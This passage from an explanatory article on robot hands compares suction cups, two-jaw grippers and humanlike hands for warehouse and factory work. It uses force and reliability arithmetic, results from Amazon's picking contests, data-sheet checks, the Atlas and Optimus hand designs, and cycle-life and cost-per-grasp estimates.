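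Antonio Bicchi, an Italian roboticist, proposed a different response in *Hands for Dexterous Manipulation and Robust Grasping: A Difficult Road Toward Simplicity* (2000). He distinguished hands that imitate human anatomy from hands built for practical jobs, and argued that the second kind should use as few actuators and as simple a set of sensors as the task allows. Fewer parts make a hand cheaper and more reliable. If each motor and its tendon has a 2% chance of failing in a given month, a hand with one motor has a 98% chance of lasting the month without a failure, and a hand with 20 has only a 67% chance. Bicchi also warned that simple hands create difficult problems of their own, because a designer has to get varied behaviour from very few controls.

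Aaron Dollar, then a doctoral student of Robert Howe at Harvard, built a hand of this kind in the 2000s. According to Walsh, he noticed that the tendon for a finger's outer joint also curled the middle joint, so the second tendon was unnecessary. His finished hand had four fingers with two joints each, one motor and no sensors. A pulley split the motor's pull among the fingers, so when one finger touched the object and stopped, the others kept closing. The hand gripped a volleyball even when the ball was off centre, and kept working after Dollar tapped it with a hammer. Under remote control, it lifted a half-full wine glass without spilling.

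The Pisa/IIT SoftHand, which Bicchi helped to develop, also has one motor but looks more like a human hand. Its 19 joints move together in a pattern that human fingers tend to follow, but each joint gives way separately when the fingers meet an object. Each hand of ARMAR-6, a humanoid built for maintenance work, has 14 joints and two motors, one for the fingers and one for the thumb, according to KIT's *Robot Hands and Hand Prosthetics*.

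Underactuated hands did reach commercial use. Lael Odhner, who worked with Dollar for six years, co-founded RightHand Robotics, which makes robots that pick items in warehouses. But a single motor can't move one finger while the others hold still, so these hands succeeded mainly at grasping.

### Whether control or hardware was to blame

Another explanation is that humanlike hands stayed in laboratories because nobody could control them, so customers had no reason to pay for better ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute the Shadow Hand's limited adoption to the difficulty of controlling it. Knight says he can build a dexterous hand at laboratory cost, "but we can't control it yet", although he also lists touch sensing among the main obstacles.

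The best evidence for this view comes from running new software on old hands. The Shadow Hand had been on sale for 13 years when it learned to turn the block. DLR's *Breakthrough in robotics research with adaptive AI* (2023) reports that Justin learned to turn objects in its hand after two to three hours of training in simulation. Justin's Hand II was more than twenty years old by then. These hands could do more than anyone had got them to do, so control was a real limit on turning objects in the hand.

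Such demonstrations don't show that the hands could have done enough useful work to justify their cost. An engineer could test this by running an old hand with a working policy until the hand fails, repairing it, and repeating this for several months. If the hand ran for thousands of hours between repairs, poor control would better explain its absence from factories, but if it ran for only tens, better software would not have made it useful there.

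Customers who operate robots by remote control offer another test, because a person already controls the robot. The da Vinci surgical robot is a partial example. Neither a lack of money nor a lack of skilled control explains its two small jaws, but its instruments also have to fit through small incisions. Nuclear plants and bomb-disposal teams would be a better comparison. If they tried humanlike hands and rejected them because they broke, hardware was the obstacle, whereas demand was lacking if they found that two jaws were enough.

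Sales could also have helped to separate the explanations if control had improved while hands stayed the same. OpenAI's work in 2018 and 2019 came close to this test, but it produced no software that a factory could buy. Alex Ray, one of Dactyl's engineers, said there was no plan to commercialise it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence driven robot hand spends a hundred years teaching itself*. Later sales are harder to interpret because, as Pei describes, hands became cheaper between 2024 and 2026 while training data and learning methods also improved.

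## Choosing between suction cups, simple grippers and humanlike hands

While laboratories struggled with humanlike hands, companies that needed robots to pick things up bought suction cups and two-jaw grippers. An engineer equipping a warehouse or factory still starts with those and moves to something more complex only if the job requires it.

### Matching the tool to the job

The engineer first lists the objects the robot will handle, with their weights, surfaces and weak points. The list should also include the forces involved, whether the robot must turn an object after pickup, the time available for each pick, and the failure rate the customer will tolerate. The best choice is usually the simplest end effector that meets these requirements. The table applies this rule to six typical items.

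| Item | What matters | After pickup | Simplest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of crackers | Flat, light cardboard | Put it down | One suction cup |
| T-shirt in a plastic bag | Smooth but loose surface | Put it down | One or more suction cups |
| 23 kg parcel | Weight | Put it down | Several suction cups |
| Wire-mesh pencil cup | Holes that let air through | Put it down | Two jaws |
| Pencil | Too narrow for most cups | Put it down | Two jaws |
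| Cordless drill | Trigger | Aim it and pull the trigger | Drill fixed to the arm, or a hand |

A tool doesn't always have to pick every item. Suppose a station handles 10,000 items a day, of which suction can pick 93% and jaws another 5%. That leaves 200 items for a person to pick. At 15 seconds each, this takes 50 minutes a day, which is the most labour a humanlike hand could save.

### How suction holds an object

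A pump lowers the air pressure inside a suction cup, and the surrounding air presses the object against it. The holding force is the pressure difference times the area of the cup. *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (Wade-McCue, Kelly-Boxall and colleagues, 2017) describes Cartman, a robot with a suction cup 40 mm across and 0.00126 m² in area. At 60 kPa below atmospheric pressure, a common working vacuum, the force is 60,000 × 0.00126, or about 75 N. Lifting a 1 kg item while accelerating it upwards at 5 m/s² takes 1 × (9.8 + 5), or about 15 N, so the cup has a safety factor of 5.

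Engineers commonly want a safety factor of at least 2 when the cup holds an object from above and 4 when it holds a vertical side. On a vertical side, only friction stops the object from sliding down, so with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the same cup can carry about 38 N and the safety factor drops to 2.5.

A suction cup that can hold five times the load when centred can still fail if it attaches off-centre. If the cup attaches 10 cm from the item's centre of mass, the item tips about the far edge of the cup. The 75 N suction force acts 2 cm from that edge and resists with 75 × 0.02 = 1.5 N·m, but the 15 N load acts 12 cm from it and exerts 15 × 0.12 = 1.8 N·m, so the cup peels off.

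Leaks are the other common cause of failure. If air enters fast enough to reduce the pressure difference to 10 kPa, the force drops to 13 N and the 1 kg item falls. Cartman's cup could lift a mesh pencil cup only by its base and also struggled with the two heaviest items in the set. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) adds pens, pencils and the narrow bar of a metal dumbbell to the objects that suction can't pick. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, Amazon Robotics, 2025) lists round bottles, plush toys and transparent containers as difficult, and warns that a bad pick can open a box or tear its packaging.

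A stronger flow of air can hold an object despite a gap at the suction cup's rim. Many teams in Amazon's first picking contest used vacuum cleaners to provide this flow. The drawback is a slower release, as Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) note in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*.

### How two jaws hold an object

A parallel-jaw gripper holds an object by friction on two opposite faces. If each jaw presses with force N and the friction coefficient is μ, the grip can carry 2μN. The force each jaw needs is therefore

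N = safety factor × mass × (g + acceleration) ÷ 2μ.

For the same 1 kg item, with μ = 0.5 and a safety factor of 2, each jaw must press with 30 N. If the item has a slippery plastic wrapper with μ = 0.2, the force rises to 74 N, which may crush the contents. Suction avoids this squeeze and needs only one exposed face. Jaws need two roughly parallel faces, an opening wide enough to span them, and free space on both sides for the fingers, but they can hold mesh, cloth and pencils, and they don't need an airtight surface.

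### Amazon's picking contests

From 2015 to 2017 Amazon ran a yearly contest for robots that pick products from shelves or bins without human help. The first had 26 teams, whose tools ranged from suction cups to humanlike hands. Each robot had 20 minutes to find and remove 12 products, and about half the teams scored nothing. A team from the Technical University of Berlin won with a suction-only robot that picked ten. MIT came second with seven, using suction, a gripper and a spatula-like fingernail.

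In Correll and colleagues' survey after the contest, eight of the nine teams that reported using suction had scored points, compared with only five teams without suction. The teams also differed in software and experience, so the tool may not explain the whole gap, and the contest favoured suction because only two of its 25 products were hard to pick up with it. Still, seven teams said they would add suction or switch to it. Fifteen teams agreed that humanlike hands were "not on the critical path" to widespread use of autonomous robots, and five disagreed.

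The robot that won the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge had a gripper that combined a suction cup with a pinching mechanism. In *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016) report that this gripper could grasp all 39 products, including a dumbbell and a mesh pencil cup, though not always reliably. The robot put 11 of 12 items on the shelf in 7 minutes 10 seconds, or one every 39 seconds. It did worse at taking items off the shelf, picking 9 of 12 in almost 15 minutes.

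Cartman, the 2017 winner, carried a suction tool and a two-jaw gripper on opposite sides of its wrist, which rotated to switch between them. Wade-McCue and colleagues used suction for 32 of the products they had practised with and the jaws for nine. In tests, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts on items lying apart and 83% in clutter. The jaws did worst with a pair of scissors, which they picked up in about one attempt in four, because the vision software often missed the blades, the better place to grip, and detected only the handles.

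### What warehouses bought

Most of Amazon's robots do not grasp products. They slide under a shelf and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), citing an interview with Scott Dresser of Amazon Robotics, reports that by October 2026 the company had over a million robots but only a few thousand arms that handle items or packages. Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026.

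Amazon says that three of its arm systems, Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow, use suction cups. Robin moves packages from a conveyor to mobile robots, and Amazon says it has more than 1,000 Robin arms. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) puts the fleet's output at up to 6 million packages a day. Spread over 1,000 arms, that would be one package per arm every 14 seconds, day and night. Cardinal lifts packages of up to 50 pounds (23 kg) into carts. Lifting the heaviest of these would take nine cups of Cartman's size, assuming the pressure and acceleration used above and a safety factor of 2.

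*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) later showed that better software can reduce missed picks without changing the cups. The study used a tool with eight cups in work cells resembling Robin's. The existing program proposed a pick, and a learned model then shifted and rotated the tool to improve the seal. Over a million picks with each method, the share of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. At 6 million packages a day, the model would prevent about 26,000 misses. It did not help when no pick was physically possible, which happened about 4.5% of the time with either method.

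A 1.8% failure rate would be far too high for the car factory that Rodriguez described, where lines reach 99.7% reliability. It is acceptable in package sorting because a missed package often stays on the conveyor, and the robot tries again. A package that falls outside the conveyor is a bigger problem because a person has to remove it.

Sparrow's job is harder because it picks products before anyone has packed them. Amazon says the latest version can handle over 200 million different products, but that figure doesn't measure how often it succeeds. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected from Amazon's suction picking of loose items, about 92% of attempts succeeded. For crowded shelves, Amazon has developed another arm, Vulcan, which has a sense of touch.

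Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a suction gripper, unloads boxes from trucks and containers. DHL has reported rates of up to 700 boxes an hour and, according to Van Houten in *Our robotic future*, signed on for more than 1,000 additional units. A humanlike hand would add little because the boxes, though heavy, have flat faces and Stretch only has to move them.

According to Brooks, soft shipping packages and suction cups have evolved together, so that suction now picks up these packages faster and more easily than any other method. A company that controls its packaging can therefore reduce the number of objects that are hard to pick up instead of buying a better tool. For example, putting a mesh pencil cup in a smooth bag lets suction lift it. This only works until someone has to open the bag, and loose film can wrinkle under the suction cup and break the seal.

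### What simple tools cannot do

A suction cup holds an object in one position relative to the arm, and a two-finger gripper does nearly the same. Neither can roll a pen between fingertips or hold a spray bottle while squeezing its trigger. The blog post *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* also lists long or thin objects, door handles and tools designed for people as things two-finger grippers handle badly.

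Long objects are hard for simple grippers to hold by one end because small pads resist twisting poorly. Suppose two round pads 20 mm across each press with 30 N on the handle of a 300 g spatula, 12 cm from its centre of mass. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the pads can resist about 0.2 N·m, but the spatula's weight exerts 0.35 N·m, so it swings down. The gripper could carry the spatula by its middle, but cooking with it requires a firm hold on the handle. A humanlike hand can hold the handle firmly by wrapping several fingers around it, which spreads the contact over most of its length.

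Clutter limits every tool that has to fit between objects. Team Delft built a slim gripper 40 cm long to reach the back of the shelf, but the team still had most of its difficulties finding a path to the target that touched nothing else. In some bins, the items blocked one another and the robot got stuck. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to their planning method, which treated contact with anything but the target as a collision. They concluded that manipulation requires contact with the surroundings. A hand with more fingers would not have solved this problem, and its extra width might have made it worse.

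Engineers have several ways to avoid buying a hand:

- **Changing tools.** If one item in ten needs a different tool, and each swap takes 4 seconds there and 4 seconds back, an 8-second pick takes 8.8 seconds on average. Sorting the work so that similar items come together reduces this further. A drill can also be bolted to the arm and switched on electrically, which removes the need for a trigger finger.
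- **Adding an arm.** One arm can hold an object while the other takes a new grip, or move an obstacle out of the way. The team that came third in 2015 had suction on one arm and a simple hand on the other. Extra arms add cost and coordination, however. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it in operations by February 2026, according to Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*.
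- **Pressing the object against a surface.** The gripper holds the object loosely and pushes it against a table or wall, so that it slides or turns between the jaws. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* cites a gripper with two fingers and one motor that controlled three degrees of freedom of an object in this way.
- **Improving the wrist.** The same review cites research on prostheses in which a flexible wrist mattered more than dexterous fingers.

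These methods work best when the engineer knows the objects and can arrange the workspace. In a home, there may be no free surface to push against, and the robot can't carry a special tool for every object.

### Whether a world built for hands needs hands

"The world is built around humans," a Boston Dynamics vice president told Van Houten in explaining the design of Atlas. Pei notes that people designed tools, containers, fasteners and keyboards for five fingers and an opposable thumb. But a robot does not necessarily need the same hand, because it can operate many of these objects in other ways.

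Two competitions tested robotic and prosthetic hands on tasks designed for people. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, robots had to open a door, turn a valve and cut a hole in a wall with a power tool. Fifteen of 25 teams used an underactuated hand with three or four fingers, and none of the other ten used a humanlike hand with a motor for every joint, according to *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*. The winner of a Cybathlon race, in which users of arm prostheses perform everyday tasks, wore a hook operated by body movements. A skilled user can therefore do many household jobs with a very simple tool. But these results may also reflect how fragile and hard to control humanlike hands were at the time.

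The review compares 93 hands from 125 papers published between 2019 and 2025. It leaves out suction and soft fingers, so it can't show whether hands outperform them. For each hand, the reviewers recorded which skills it had demonstrated, using categories devised by Dollar, and how many of an object's degrees of freedom it could control within the grasp. They calculated rank correlations, in which 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two measures put the hands in the same order.

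| Feature of the hand | Correlation with control of an object sliding or rolling in the grasp | Correlation with number of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Degrees of freedom | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Motors | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Only the correlations in the right-hand column were statistically significant, and the review concludes that in-hand manipulation does not benefit from humanlike form. The statistics support this only weakly. For motors, the correlation with in-hand control was slightly larger than the correlation with the number of skills, but it was not significant because it came from 30 hands instead of 89. However, the in-hand correlations almost disappeared when the reviewers counted each paper separately. Few of the papers pushed complex hands to their limits, so the data can't show how much these hands could do.

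At least some in-hand manipulation doesn't require a humanlike hand. Three hands with only four motors each controlled all six degrees of freedom of an object, using either three fingers or two opposing pairs of fingers. The reviewers recorded only whether a hand could perform a skill, so a humanlike hand might still be faster or more reliable.

The link between complexity and the number of skills is also uncertain, partly because researchers who own a complex hand have more reason to try varied tasks with it. The scoring rules also favoured some designs. Any hand that could form a flat surface with its palm and fingers got credit for holding an object on its open palm, even if nobody had tried it.

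The review suggests three fingers as a possible compromise, and Boston Dynamics reached a similar conclusion for Atlas. In Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*, Price calls three the "fewest amount of fingers that can achieve very complex manipulations and tasks". But Rodriguez says in the same article that Boston Dynamics' grippers are gradually becoming more humanlike. One reason is that five-fingered hands could use tools that factories already own.

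The value of a hand that can use existing tools depends on how many tools the robot needs. Suppose an adapter that lets a gripper hold and operate a tool costs $1,000, and a humanlike hand costs $15,000 more than the gripper. The hand is then cheaper only if the robot uses more than 15 tools, and repairs to the hand would raise that number. A maintenance robot might need that many, but a robot that drives the same screws all day would not. The robot must also be able to control the hand. Matei Ciocarlie, a roboticist at Columbia University, says in Farabee (2021), *Smarter Machines*, that there is no point in building a hand with five fingers and more than 20 joints without a clear plan for controlling it.

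Figure and other humanoid companies also say that human form lets their robots learn from videos of people. Pei cites a study called Liber-0, in which a more humanlike robot gained more from the same human data. If that holds widely, a humanlike hand could be worth buying even for tasks a gripper can physically do, because each new task would need less robot data.

Engineers can also get matching data by recording people using a handheld copy of the robot's gripper, as Chi and colleagues did for tossing objects. These recordings need no conversion from five fingers to two jaws, but someone has to make them specially, whereas huge quantities of ordinary video of people working already exist. Ordinary video can also help a simple gripper, as it did in the *ImMimic* experiment. But that task needed no in-hand manipulation, for which converting human finger movements to two jaws would be much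 harder.

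## How to judge a current robot hand

Engineers who need a hand with fingers now have many to choose from. Pei compares more than 40, priced from about $230 to over $100,000. Most of the specifications come from the manufacturers, who don't all measure the same way, and the most useful ones are often missing. Of the 21 commercial and humanoid hands in Pei's main table, only seven have a figure for force or payload, and only two have one for cycle life.

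### What to look for on the data sheet

| Entry | What to ask the maker | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | How many joints have their own motor? Does the count include the wrist? | Count the motors |
| Force | Is it for one fingertip or the whole hand, and for how long? | Press on a scale for ten minutes |
| Thumb range | Which fingertips can the thumb reach, and how hard can it press there? | Pinch a force gauge with each finger in turn |
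| Mass | Does it include motors in the forearm? | Weigh everything beyond the elbow |
| Speed | Is it for an empty hand or a loaded one? | Time a full grip on the real object |
| Heat | When does the hand start to reduce its force? | Log the motor temperature for a whole shift |
| Repair time | Which parts can the user replace? | Watch someone replace a finger |
| Cycle life | At what load, and what counted as a failure? | Lift the heaviest item 10,000 times |

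DoF counts are hard to compare even when they are accurate. The Californian company 1X advertises 25 for the hand of its household humanoid Neo, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, but Pei's entry for the same hand includes the wrist. Motor counts can also overstate a hand's DoF. Xiaomi's hand has 26 motors for 21 DoF, probably because some joints have two motors that pull against each other, as in the Awiwi hand.

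Payload is a poor measure of how hard a hand can squeeze, because a bag can hang from bent fingers. The Chinese maker Linkerbot rates its O30 hand for 30 kg. Fingertip forces are much lower. Sharpa lists 20 N for its Wave hand, and Wuji lists about 15 N for its hand. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a thumb and finger that each press with 20 N can hold 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 N, or about 2 kg. A safety factor of two reduces that to 1 kg. Neither Sharpa's hand nor Wuji's could turn the stiff lock in the first section, which required 50 N.

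Makers rarely say how long a hand can sustain its force, so a buyer should ask. In the *Ruka-v2* study, for example, the Wuji Hand throttled after about 40 minutes.

The speed on a data sheet is often measured with the hand empty. Castro Ornelas and colleagues took 4.5 rad/s as the highest finger speed that everyday tasks require. A finger that reaches this speed with no load closes through 90° in 0.35 seconds. If its speed falls linearly with load and reaches zero at maximum force, it moves half as fast when it presses with half that force.

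A hand's mass depends on where its motors are. The Shadow Hand weighs about 4.3 kg with its forearm, while Unitree's Dex5-S, which has its motors in the hand, weighs 620 g. An arm that can carry 5 kg could lift an object of about 0.7 kg with the Shadow Hand and about 4.4 kg with the Dex5-S.

Repair time can matter as much as the failure rate. Suppose a hand breaks once every 100 working hours. The robot is available 98% of the time if the user can replace the faulty part in two hours, but only 68% of the time if it stands idle for 48 working hours until a new hand arrives. Some designers have planned for quick repairs. The open-source ORCA hand has joints that dislocate before they break, and the tendons of the MM-Hand, a research design, have quick-release connectors.

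### Why all 33 grasps prove little

Many makers and researchers report how many of 33 standard grasp types their hand can form. The list, called the GRASP taxonomy, covers the ways people hold objects, from a fist around a hammer to a pinch on a coin. Pei argues that the count no longer distinguishes designs, because cheap hands now routinely form every grasp. DexLink, whose parts cost under $400, and CRAFT, at under $600, both form all 33.

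BiDexHand, another open design, also completes the list, but its peak fingertip force averages only 2.14 N. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, a pinch with that force holds about 220 g with no safety margin, less than a full drink can weighs. A hand gets credit for a grasp if it forms the right shape around an object, even if it can't squeeze hard, hold on for an hour, or change grasps without dropping the object.

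Thumb tests are slightly more demanding. In the Kapandji test, which doctors use on patients, the tip of the thumb must touch points along the index finger, across the other fingertips and down to the base of the little finger. BiDexHand misses two of the eleven positions because the joint at the base of its thumb can't move far enough. But DexLink gets the top score, and this test doesn't measure force either.

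A good hand shape helps less with turning an object within the grasp than with holding it, because the fingers have to let go and take hold again in the right order. 1X says Neo's hand can pick coins from a wallet, screw in a light bulb and plug in a USB-C charger. To judge a video of such tasks, a viewer needs to know how many attempts it took, whether a person controlled the hand, whether the film runs at normal speed and how much the object weighs. Success on 50 varied objects in one unbroken shot would be better evidence of a hand's ability than 33 photographs of grasps.

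### Four ways to drive the fingers

The table gives the makers' or designers' own figures, mostly as Pei collected them. A dash means that Pei found no published figure.

| Hand | Drive | Degrees of freedom | Mass | Force | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Dex5-S | Direct | 22 | 620 g | – | about $6,500 |
| Sharpa Wave | Direct | 22 | – | 20 N per fingertip | – |
| Linkerbot O6 | Linkage | 6 | – | over 3 kg per finger | about $930 |
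| DexLink (open) | Linkage | 16 motors, 20 joints | 320 g | – | under $400 in parts |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | Tendon | 22, plus the wrist | – | – | – |
| Figure 03 | Tendon | about 20 | – | – | – |
| 1X Neo | Tendon | 25 with the wrist | – | – | – |
| Aero Hand Open | Tendon | 7 motors, 16 joints | 374 g | – | $314 in parts |
| Xiaomi | Hybrid | 21 | – | – | – |

In a hand, "direct drive" usually means that each joint has its own small motor and gearbox in the finger or palm, not that the motor has no gears. Because each motor moves one joint independently, the hand is easier to simulate and train. The weakness is that the hand has little room for motors. Unitree's Dex5-S weighs 620 g and has 22 driven joints, which leaves about 28 g for each joint's motor, gears and share of the frame. The GL30 motor in Castro Ornelas and colleagues' finger weighs 41 g alone. A buyer should therefore ask Unitree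 how much fingertip force the hand can sustain before judging it by its number of joints.

In a linkage hand, small motors push rods that bend several joints together. These hands are stiff, strong and cheap, and were the most common type on the first humanoids put to work. A six-motor version can close firmly around a part but can barely turn it. DexLink and the 20-DoF ByteDexter show that this limit comes from the number of motors rather than the rods.

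Tendons keep the fingers slim but add friction and stretch, as the Shadow Hand's users found. Software can now correct some of this, but it cannot stop tendons from wearing out. Pei describes a neural network that predicted tendon forces to within 3% of the motors' maximum. It reduced the mismatch between simulated and real fingers by 41% and made the fingertips follow commands 50% more accurately.

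Hybrid hands, such as Xiaomi's, use tendons to close the hand forcefully and motors or rods in the palm to spread the fingers and move the thumb. This design combines the strength of forearm motors with precise thumb control, but Pei rates hybrids as the most complex hands and the most expensive to maintain.

Hands with motors in the palm also suit factories that already own robot arms. Optimus, Figure 03 and Neo have their hand motors in the forearm, which suits companies that design the whole robot.

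### How many joints are worth having

Xiaomi has published the most detailed case for more joints. Its engineers analysed 1,827 standard operating procedures, the written instructions for factory jobs. According to Pei, hands with 17–21 DoF averaged a stable-grasp rate 15–38% higher than hands with 6–15, and the benefit diminished beyond 23. Xiaomi also looked for joints that don't need their own motor, treating two joints as candidates for coupling if their movements had a correlation above 0.8. For example, the last joint of a finger bends about a third as far as the one before it, so a rod or tendon can link the two.

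If the percentages are relative, a simple hand that grasps stably 70% of the time would do so between 80% and 97% of the time with more joints. That gain could decide whether a robot is worth buying. But the study was not a controlled experiment, and Xiaomi ran it while designing a hand with 21 DoF, which is at the top of the range that performed best. The comparison also puts hands with 6 DoF and 15 DoF in the same group, so it can't show where most of the gain occurs between them. The 1,827 procedures may include hundreds that a two-jaw gripper could do, which an average would not show. A stable grasp is also only the start of a job, and the figures don't cover each hand's speed or how often it breaks.

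Pei expects two kinds of hand to survive, one with 6–12 DoF for fast industrial picking and one with 20–22 DoF for research and general-purpose humanoids. Boston Dynamics has chosen a DoF count between those ranges.

### Atlas gains a finger but not a fifth

The first gripper on Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid often failed with extended use, according to Popular Science. Its successor had three fingers and seven actuators, two for each finger and an extra one for the thumb. In October 2026 the company presented a hand with four fingers and 13 degrees of freedom, four in the thumb and three in each of the other fingers. Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) quotes the company as saying it designed the old hand to grasp objects and the new one to manipulate them.

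Boston Dynamics says the thumb can slide along all the other fingers and the hand can carry more than 45 kg, as the old hand could. It can also hold a drill, grinder or nail gun while one finger pulls the trigger. It is the size of a large human hand, so it can use tools and reach into spaces made for people.

To decide whether Atlas needed a little finger, staff bound their own little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* that they concluded a fifth finger would not justify three more actuators. The test was sensible and easy to run, but it somewhat underestimated the little finger's value because the bound finger still added width and strength to every grip. It showed what people lose when the finger can't move independently, which is less than what Atlas loses by not having one.

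The gain in reliability is easier to estimate. If each actuator has the 2% monthly chance of failure assumed in an earlier example, a hand with seven actuators has an 87% chance of lasting a month without a failure, one with 13 has a 77% chance, and one with 16 has a 72% chance. Boston Dynamics uses the same type of actuator for all 13 joints and builds it as a replaceable module, so a customer would need to stock only one kind of spare actuator.

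Rodriguez told IEEE Spectrum, "Hands are a ruthless design trade-off," and said that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture (Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*). He was describing competitors' hands. Neither Europa Press nor Фокин gives a cycle life for his own company's hand, and the company had only begun transferring policies trained in simulation to the real hand.

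### The Optimus hand

Tesla chose the opposite compromise, with five fingers and as many joints as it could drive. Motors in the palm made the hand too large, so the company moved them to the forearm. droids describes the resulting patents, in which each finger has roughly four DoF and three tendons. Three tendons can control at most three movements independently, so at least one joint must follow another. Pei counts all 22 DoF of the hand as active, but if Tesla builds the fingers as patented, the hand has fewer independent movements than that.

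The tendons also cross the wrist, which can pull on them as it bends. If a tendon passes 5 mm to one side of the wrist's axis, bending the wrist by 60° changes the length of the tendon's path by about 5 mm. If the tendon acts 1 cm from the knuckle's axis, this turns the finger by about 30° even though its motor hasn't moved. Tesla's patent addresses this with curved guides that rearrange the tendons inside the wrist from a horizontal row to a vertical stack, so that their path lengths change less.

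The new hand did not end the delays. In October 2025 Musk expected to show the third version of Optimus early in 2026, and reports said he had abandoned that year's production target mainly because of the hand, according to the investor news site longportapp.cn. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that by September 2026 Tesla had raised output about tenfold in a few months but still had trouble with the hands and automated equipment on its production lines. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026), which draws on the same investigation, adds that Tesla kept most of the robots for testing and data collection and was developing a touch-sensing glove that workers could replace quickly, instead of building the sensors into the fingers.

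On 21 October Tesla announced that production had started in Fremont, California, and called the first robots production quality. It did not disclose how many it had made, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). On the earnings call, executives said that most of the robot's electromechanical design was stabilizing, except for the hand. Lambert reports that an Optimus engineer named custom gears as a remaining reliability concern. Musk said that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, even though they can't heal as skin does. Because these gear and fingertip problems are unresolved, "production quality" means only that a factory can assemble the hand.

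At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that deliveries to outside customers would begin around the end of 2027, initially for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. Round-the-clock work is the hardest test of a hand's durability.

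### How long a hand lasts

A warehouse robot makes 8,000–10,000 grasps a day, and makers rate leading hands for 300,000–500,000 cycles, according to Pei. At that rate, a hand would last between 30 days (300,000 ÷ 10,000) and 62 days (500,000 ÷ 8,000). To last a year, it would need to survive about 3–3.7 million cycles. On the October call, Musk said Tesla had to make sure Optimus would not wear out after a month of use, which is close to the 30-day estimate.

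The calculation holds only if the loads in the warehouse match those in the maker's test. Under the standard formula for ball bearings, life falls with the cube of the load. If a whole hand wore out that way, doubling the load would cut 300,000 cycles to 37,500, or less than four days of work at 10,000 items a day. Load affects the life of gears and tendons differently, and a robot that mostly picks up light bags might outlast its rating. In-hand manipulation also shortens the hand's life because it takes more finger movements per item. If each item requires five movements instead of one, a hand rated for 300,000 movements lasts six days at the same daily rate.

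Pei cites reports from integrators, the companies that install robots for customers, that some popular hands break after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object. That is one six-thousandth of a 300,000-cycle rating, so overload is a likelier cause than gradual wear. The object weighs 49 N, and pinching it with a friction coefficient of 0.5 would take 49 N from each side, two to three times the fingertip force Sharpa and Wuji advertise. Wrapping the whole hand around the object would spread the load. Without knowing which hands failed or how they gripped, a buyer can't use these reports to predict when another hand will need replacing, but they are a good reason to ignore any cycle-life rating that doesn't state the load.

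Failures during paid work are more informative than test bench results. Figure reported that in its pilot at a BMW factory, the forearm failed more often than any other part. Moving motors from the hand to the forearm can therefore move the repairs there too.

Test results should also include the number of hands tested. ORCA ran for 10,000 consecutive cycles without a failure, which is impressive for a hand whose parts cost less than 2,000 Swiss francs, but is only about one day of warehouse work. If failures occur at random, one such run shows with 95% confidence only that the average life exceeds about 3,300 cycles. Testing ten hands until all of them broke would give a much better estimate.

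### Cheaper hands or longer-lived ones

Some hands with many joints now cost far less than the established research models. The Allegro Hand, with four fingers and 16 DoF, costs about $17,000. LEAP, an open design with the same number of each, costs about $2,000 to build and outperformed the Allegro in tests by LEAP's designers. The Dex5-S has more driven joints than the Shadow Hand and costs less than a tenth as much. These comparisons are rough, because some prices include assembly and support while others cover only parts. Growing sales may help lower prices further. Market trackers put Chinese sales at 19,200 hands in 2025 and forecast 70,200 for 2026, though nobody has audited the figures.

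Hands are easier to compare by cost per grasp, which is the price divided by the number of grasps the hand lasts. A Wuji Hand at about $16,000 that lasts the 300,000 grasps its maker claims costs 5.3 cents per grasp. A $6,500 hand with the same life would cost 2.2 cents, and a $314 hand that lasted only 10,000 grasps would cost 3.1 cents. A worker who earns $20 and picks 600 items an hour costs 3.3 cents per item. At these rates, the hand alone can cost most or all of what the robot saves in wages.

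Halving a hand's price lowers the cost per grasp as much as doubling its life does, but doubling its life also halves the number of stoppages. If 100 robots each made 10,000 grasps a day with one 300,000-cycle hand, the fleet would need more than three replacement hands a day, whatever their price. Pei concludes that durability under realistic loads, rather than DoF, is now the binding constraint. For warehouses and factories, the arithmetic supports that conclusion, at least where a robot with such a hand can already do the job.

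A laboratory that makes 200 grasps a day would take about four years to reach 300,000 grasps. Price was a larger obstacle than durability for such a laboratory, and low-cost designs have largely removed that obstacle. With the same rating, the hand of a household robot that makes 500 grasps a day would last about 20 months if it never lifted more than the test load. The owner would have more reason to worry about the robot lifting a heavy pan or falling onto an outstretched hand than about the number of cycles.

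## How much touch a robot needs

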